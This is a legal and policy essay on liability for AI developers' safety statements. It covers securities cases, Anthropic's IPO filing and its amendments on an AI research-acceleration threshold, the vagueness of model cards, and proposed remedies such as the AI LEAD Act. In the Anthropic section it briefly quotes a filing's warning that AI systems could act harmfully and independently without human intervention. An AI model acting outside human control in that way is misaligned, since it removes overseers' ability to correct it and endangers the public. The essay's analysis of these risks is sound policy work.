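Investors have sued over safety language after several disasters. In April 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey had told investors that its rate of injuries causing lost work time was lower than the industry average, and shareholders alleged that it had understated the rate. The company argued that its statements about safety were puffery, but a federal judge let the case continue in 2012. Massey's new owner settled for $265 million.

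Prosecutors had less success with a softer statement. After the explosion, Massey told shareholders that it did not condone safety violations and that "we strive to be in compliance with all regulations at all times". Prosecutors charged its chief executive, Don Blankenship, with securities crimes over this statement, but a jury acquitted him of those charges in 2015. It did convict him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards. Juries don't give reasons, and criminal charges require stronger proof than a civil suit, but it is hard to prove that a company did not "strive".

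The shareholder case against BP depended on where its safety program applied. Eleven workers died in the Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. BP had told investors it was making progress on a new safety management system, including in the Gulf. Shareholders alleged that the system did not cover rigs owned by contractors, such as Deepwater Horizon, which belonged to Transocean. A federal judge in Houston let them pursue claims over some of these specific statements and dismissed claims over more general ones. The closest equivalent in AI would be a developer that describes its safeguards without mentioning that they do not cover models it uses internally.

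Winning that argument did not help most of the BP shareholders much. People who bought shares before the explosion claimed that BP had understated the risk of an accident and owed them for their losses when one happened. In 2015, an appeals court upheld a decision not to let them sue as a group, because some might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk. Investors in an AI developer that understated a small chance of catastrophe could face the same problem. BP paid more, $525 million, to settle the SEC's accusation that it had misstated a number by telling investors that up to 5,000 barrels of oil a day were leaking when its own data suggested far more.

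Two other SEC cases concern statements similar to AI safety documentation. Vale, a Brazilian mining company, assured investors in its sustainability reports that auditors had certified its dams as stable. One of the dams collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. The SEC alleged that Vale had obtained certificates by manipulating the audits, and Vale settled for $55.9 million in 2023 without admitting or denying the allegations. After the first crash of a 737 MAX, Boeing called the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies", although an internal review had already identified a safety problem in its flight-control software. Boeing settled for $200 million in 2022. The SEC found only negligence, which would not be enough for a private suit under Rule 10b-5.

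### Exaggerated claims about AI

The SEC has also brought cases over "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate their use of AI or its abilities. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle such charges. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a voice assistant for drive-through restaurants. Presto claimed the product removed the need for staff to take orders, but off-site workers had to help with most orders. The company was short of money and paid no penalty.

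In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed over 90% of purchases. They alleged that the true rate was effectively zero and that contractors did the work by hand.

These cases concern what AI could do, not how safe it was, and the facts were easy to check, such as whether a person took the order. As of early December 2026, the SEC does not appear to have brought a case over an AI developer's safety tests. If it does, it will probably challenge a number that the developer's own records contradict, as it did with BP.

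### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 in the largest IPO so far, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. It set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). These investors paid $83 a share, and the stock opened at $111.50 on the first day (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

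If Anthropic's shares had fallen to $60 when investors sued under section 11 over a false statement in the registration statement, someone who paid the $83 offering price could claim up to $23 a share. Someone who paid $111.50 at the opening would have the same limit, because the law excludes any part of the purchase price above the offering price.

The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing are unusually long. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Each extra warning also makes it harder for investors to claim later that the company misled them, so the length does not prove candor.

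*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports a warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The Facebook ruling shows that describing an event as only a possibility can cause legal trouble if it has already occurred. Whether Anthropic's wording does so would depend on what it disclosed elsewhere in the filing about past incidents, such as those the European Commission is investigating.

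Anthropic corrected one warning of this kind itself. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of a passage about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The table sets the three versions beside the company's safety documents. The threshold is the point, defined in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, at which AI doubles the pace of progress.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
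|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of two |
| October 26 | Registration statement | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold |
| November 2 | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in time in the past, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
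| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | It did not consider this model to have met the threshold, but was uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on expected progress |

The first amendment to the registration statement replaced a hypothetical risk with an admission. Section 11 applies to the statement as it read when it took effect, so the October wording alone would not make Anthropic liable under that section.

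The second amendment is harder to classify. Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models. It is a fact that Anthropic made this decision, but the expectation behind it is an opinion about the future. The safe harbor doesn't protect that opinion because it appeared in an IPO document. Under *Omnicare*, investors could assume that Anthropic had made a serious forecast, but they could not sue just because it turned out wrong. They would need to show, for example, that the company had done no real analysis or had left out results that conflicted with its conclusion.

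Outsiders cannot easily check this. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not name the future models, say how much acceleration it expected from them, or give a date. Forecasts for future models were also among the evidence that Anthropic stopped METR from publishing. A court could order Anthropic to produce the forecasts, but only after investors had found enough other evidence to survive a motion to dismiss.

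The filing and the system card are consistent because, as Zinner points out, the card covers one model, the filing covers the company's overall direction, and Anthropic's policy lets it treat the threshold as met based on what it will "observe or expect". But a customer who read only the card would have learned that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, while an investor who read the filing the next day would have learned that the company had. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The threat of section 11 liability may help explain why the clearest statement was in the document for investors.

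The August report would probably survive an *Omnicare* challenge despite the doubts that METR raised, because Anthropic had an analysis behind its public statement.

Investors could not easily enforce Anthropic's plans for what happens at the threshold, either. The company told them it was still "evaluating the implications". Its scaling policy describes security and alignment work that the company intends to do. The policy separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following" them alone.

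Investors and the public can also want opposite things from the same statement. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the filing as downplaying both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. If Anthropic later delayed a profitable model for safety reasons, shareholders might complain that it had not warned them clearly enough. The public would have more reason to complain if Anthropic released the model despite the safety concerns.

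### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June IPO, according to CBS News. Ortutay counted 38 pages of risk factors in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages, compared with 93 in Anthropic's 335-page filing. SpaceX sells rockets and satellite internet as well as AI, so an error about one model's safety is less likely to be material to its investors than to Anthropic's.

OpenAI confidentially filed IPO documents in 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*) but later ruled out an IPO that year (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). Section 11 does not cover a draft that never takes effect. Rule 10b-5 applies to private share sales, so OpenAI's existing investors have some protection, but without a market price to rely on, they would have to prove that they personally relied on a misleading statement.

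### Whom the law protects

Only people who bought or sold securities can sue for damages under Rule 10b-5, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1975. The school and the injured pupil therefore cannot sue under the rule, even if the developer lied in the exact sentence they relied on. A shareholder who would have sold after an honest warning but kept the shares cannot sue either. Someone who bought shares because of the lie recovers nothing unless the price later falls.

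Securities law can therefore miss serious dangers. If a developer hid evidence that its AI was speeding up research more than it had admitted, the share price might rise when the evidence came out. The public would have faced more risk than it had been told about, but shareholders would have no loss to recover. Even successful cases mostly move money between investors, because the company or its insurer usually pays, and current shareholders bear part of the cost.

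In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that AI companies should publish a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. Risk factors are a poor substitute because they focus on risks to investors. For example, Ortutay quotes Anthropic's warning that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which "could adversely affect our business".

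Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. It says on the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. In a listed company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million would buy about 24,100 shares.

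### The two claims in the stock market

Suppose the developer of the school's chatbot is a listed company, and its share price falls after news of the pupil's injury. If both sentences of the example claim are true, shareholders have almost no case. The caveat in the second sentence also protects the developer better against investors than it does under consumer law. A parent may never read page 140 of a system card, but courts generally assume that professional investors read public documents and that share prices reflect them. The developer could still lose that protection by making reassurances much more prominent than the caveat.

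If the developer invented the 1,000 tests, the shareholders could prove a false statement and scienter. They would still have to show that the result mattered to the company's value, which would be easier if the developer sells mainly to schools than if it sells mainly to programmers. They would also have to show that the share price fell because the truth about the tests came out. If it fell only because the injury shocked people, the shareholders might recover nothing.

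Later findings affect the claim differently here than under consumer law. If the developer finds six months later that the model often fails in long conversations, most courts would not require it to update an accurate statement about past results. But if it repeats the old result to investors without mentioning the new one, it risks telling a half-truth.

The broad claim "Our models are rigorously tested for safety" falls between the JPMorgan and SolarWinds rulings, because "rigorously" is about as vague as "highly disciplined" but "tested" can be checked. A shareholder would have a reasonable case if the developer had released a model without any safety tests, but a weak one if it had run only 1,000 single-message tests. If the claim appeared in an IPO registration statement and a released model had not been tested, the developer could be liable even if the person who wrote the claim honestly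 believed it.

Even if a judge let the shareholders go ahead, the claim's vagueness could prevent them from suing as a group. Goldman Sachs had told investors that integrity and honesty were "at the heart of our business", and shareholders sued after news of its conflicts of interest sent the share price down. In 2021, the Supreme Court told lower courts to consider whether such a general statement had affected the price. Two years later, an appeals court ended the class action because Goldman's statements were too general to match the specific news that followed. A developer could make the same argument if it had published only the broad claim and the bad news was about long conversations with teenagers.

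## Does the law reward vague claims over specific ones?

Investors find it harder to sue a developer that publishes only a broad safety claim than one that publishes a failure rate. Vagueness also helps developers against customers, but it helps much less against regulators, and publishing nothing is often safer still. AI documentation is frequently vague, and some measures suggest it is getting worse, but there is little evidence that fear of lawsuits is the main reason.

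### Why a lawyer might prefer the broad claim

A customer or investor who sues over a statement has to show that it was false, and a number is much easier to disprove than a vague description. In the SolarWinds case, the judge let the SEC pursue the company's statements about passwords but dismissed its general statements about valuing security as puffery. Specific promises carry a similar risk under SB 53, because a large developer must keep the promises it makes in its framework.

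Readers may not reward precision enough to make up for this risk. In the window study, people expected about the same savings whether or not the advertisement included a qualifier. Suppose publishing the example claim instead of the broad one would bring a developer $100,000 in extra sales but add a 2% chance of losing a $10 million lawsuit. The added expected legal cost would be $200,000, so a developer that cared only about money would publish the broad claim.

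That calculation leaves out the risk of the broad claim. If the broad claim carried a 3% chance of a $10 million penalty, its expected cost would be $300,000 and the example claim would be the better choice. Broad claims do create legal risk. Florida's complaint against OpenAI quotes mostly broad assurances, and New Mexico courts have penalized Meta partly over promises with no stated limits. A precise caveat can also help in court, as OpenAI's warnings did in the *Walters* defamation case.

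Silence is harder to punish, though it can break the law where a statute requires disclosure, as SB 53, the EU's AI Act and the rules for share offerings do. No US frontier AI law requires a developer to tell a school how its chatbot handles self-harm. A developer that tests long conversations and gets bad results can therefore avoid many legal claims over its statements by publishing neither the results nor any reassurance, although an injured person could still demand the records.

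I think the law discourages publishing bad results more than it discourages being specific. A true and favorable result is fairly safe to publish in detail. An unfavorable one gives plaintiffs evidence that the developer knew of a danger, and a developer that never runs the test creates no such evidence.

### How vague is AI documentation?

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the safety sections of model cards often warn about harmful output in general terms without describing any test. They examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. They searched the model cards for safety terms based on a US government list of AI risks and recorded licenses and usage policies.

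Of the models, 99.6% had a model card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields, but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones, but documentation varied a lot by developer. These counts do not show how many cards lacked test protocols, because a keyword search does not distinguish test results from disclaimers. The finding about general warnings depends on the researchers' reading of the cards.

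The example claim is more informative than a warning that a model "may generate harmful content", because it describes a test and a gap. But these vague cards are weak evidence that fear of lawsuits makes developers write vaguely. About 61% of the models had permissive licenses, and most of those licenses already disclaim warranties, so the developers had little contract liability to fear.

The lack of a common format makes claims hard to compare. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 947 different section names in the documentation of five frontier models and 100 models on Hugging Face. Usage information alone appeared under 97 labels. They also scored 50 models and found the largest gaps in safety topics, including deception, hallucinations and child safety.

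Companies' overall openness appears to have fallen since 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their data, models and products. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

Part of the latest drop occurred because the team raised the index's standards and added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Some companies also became less open. AI21 Labs, for instance, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier.

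The index covers much more than safety, so a lower total does not prove that safety claims got vaguer. Companies usually disclosed their risk tests but often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. xAI scored only 14 on the index, but Mamirov and colleagues placed it among the best companies, at about 80%, on a scale that gave safety more weight.

Safety frameworks provide more direct evidence of lost detail. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers. Of the substantive changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. For example, one Google DeepMind threshold mentioned doubling the 2020–2024 pace of research. The company replaced it with one about "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

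Developers also described these changes poorly. In the eight revisions that came with an explanation, readers could not have fully identified 64% of the substantive changes from the explanation alone. The figure was 70% for weakened commitments and 52% for strengthened ones. Even when a mention of the general type of change was enough to count, 30% of all changes went unmentioned. Zhu relied on Claude models for much of the coding and for the reliability checks, and no second person coded the documents independently. The models often disagreed about whether a developer had fully or only partly announced a change, so the 64% figure is less certain than the finding that most changes weakened commitments.

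### Is the law the cause?

Zhu found that 72% of changes to developers' frameworks weakened them after SB 53 made the frameworks enforceable, compared with 78% before. If legal risk were driving developers toward vagueness, that share should have risen. However, this is a poor test because it compares five revisions with three, and developers knew the law was coming. It also looks at revisions of the main frameworks, while OpenAI and Anthropic put their legal commitments in separate, looser documents, which suggests that SB 53 did discourage specific promises at the two companies.

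Differences between companies are harder to explain by law. IBM scored 95 on the transparency index and xAI scored 14, although both are American. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company prioritizes it, not on industry-wide incentives. However, the companies that sell mainly to businesses were the most open. Their customers may demand more detail, and the companies may have less reason to fear lawsuits over injured teenagers.

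Competition could also keep developers quiet. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a warning about a dangerous ability also reveals a company's progress, which can lead a rival to invest sooner. In the model, more advanced companies withhold warnings more often because they have more to lose. The model does not measure what real companies do, but Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's evidence.

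### Lessons from other industries

According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI, companies sometimes bury the findings of cybersecurity investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Others then cannot learn from the failure. An AI developer could bury a bad test result for the same reason.

Medicine offers a more hopeful example. In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time, so the program may not explain the whole drop. Hospitals can also talk privately to the patient they harmed, while an AI developer that publishes a bad result informs millions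 of possible plaintiffs.

Laws requiring privacy disclosures have made privacy policies longer without making them complete. California has required commercial websites that collect personal information to post a privacy policy since 2004. Amos and colleagues studied more than a million policies in 2021 and found that policies had more than doubled in length over two decades, yet often failed to mention common tracking technologies. A law that only required AI developers to publish a system card could have the same result.

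### Five proposed remedies

Each of the main proposals would fix a different weakness in the example claim.

| Remedy | Defect it would cure | Problem it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Standard format | The claim does not name the model version or explain who graded the answers | A complete description of a weak test |
| Protection for candid disclosure | The developer may avoid testing or reporting on long conversations for fear of lawsuits | Competitors can still learn from a disclosure |
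| Outside verification | Readers cannot check the count of zero or look for hidden tests | Long conversations may remain untested |
| Duty to correct | "Longer conversations were not tested" may stay online after later tests | A developer that runs no new tests has nothing to correct |
| Ban on waiving liability | The contract may prevent a customer from recovering losses if the claim is false | A true but narrow claim gives a customer little to sue over |

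A standard format would be the easiest remedy to adopt. Chae and colleagues propose a template for reporting a model's known failures and its behavior under realistic misuse. Another useful rule, from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), is to give companies credit only for limitations specific to their own systems. The example claim's second sentence would probably get credit under that rule, but "ChatGPT can make mistakes" probably would not. In September 2026, US senators proposed having the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for some AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

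Forms can also give false comfort. Reuel and colleagues, who designed a standard format, warn that developers may present a complete record as proof of good testing. Chae and colleagues acknowledge the objection that mandatory notices, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people. They answer that model cards are for technically skilled readers, but that does not help readers without those skills, such as many parents.

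Legal protection could make developers more willing to report bad results. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbors for organizations that disclose a risk before they have a way to reduce it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* opposes a broader protection, blanket immunity for companies that meet a standard. I favor a narrow rule that stops plaintiffs from using a published caveat to prove negligence but still gives them access to the test records. A 2005 US law does something similar in medicine by protecting certain safety reports but not patients' medical records.

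Even with a generous safe harbor, companies would still have a competitive reason to stay silent. In Ding's model, paying companies to report dangers produces more warnings, but also makes each warning more likely to cause a rival to speed up. Adding a confidential channel can reduce that effect, but the school would not learn about a failed test that a company could report to a regulator that way.

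Supporters of outside verification argue that SB 53 relies too heavily on companies' own accounts. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) makes a similar criticism and points out that an earlier California bill with mandatory audits was vetoed.

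Audits help readers only if the auditors can publish enough detail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that reporting on outside audits was inconsistent and that many system cards gave little information about the auditors' methods. Thorough reviews also take a lot of staff time, as METR's work at Anthropic did.

To make corrections easier to follow, Zhu proposes that developers list every substantive change to a safety framework and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A document with all edits marked would meet this duty, though Zhu warns that it could hide important changes among trivial ones. The example claim would also need a rule that the developer update it when new results make it misleading. Developers also need to hear about failures that outsiders find. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes current channels for reporting AI flaws as fragmented, with researchers often having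 to submit the same information on several platforms.

### The AI LEAD Act

The most developed proposal to ban liability waivers is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would prohibit AI developers from using contracts or online terms to waive people's rights under the bill or to unreasonably limit liability for harm. The word "unreasonably" leaves room for some caps, but a $100 limit for a serious injury would be hard to defend.

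The bill would also treat AI systems as products, settling a question US courts have been considering since *Garcia*. Its definition of an express warranty covers any "material, positive statement" about the product. Unlike the Uniform Commercial Code, it does not expressly exclude praise or require the statement to be part of the bargain. Someone injured because a system card was false might therefore be able to sue without having bought the product or read the card. This could make developers more nervous about publishing numbers, unless courts also applied the definition to vague claims such as "rigorously tested".

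Another of the bill's definitions could reduce the advantage of publishing nothing. The bill counts testing as part of an AI system's "design" and makes developers liable for harm caused by careless design. If a developer carelessly failed to test long conversations, the injured pupil could use that failure against it even if it had published nothing. The pupil would still usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk.

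The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) supports the bill because it expects liability to make companies consider safety throughout development. Mondaq's legal commentary *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* questions whether it is fair to apply the bill to harm that happened before it became law.

The bill does not appear to have advanced beyond the Senate Judiciary Committee. PRIA's bill-tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, lists no votes, though it shows that two more senators joined as sponsors in March 2026. The bill will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Hawley was still calling for AI liability at a hearing in September, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). In October, Representative Lori Trahan presented a draft bill, the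 CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump could veto them, and he told foreign leaders that month that his administration opposes "any form of robust regulation".
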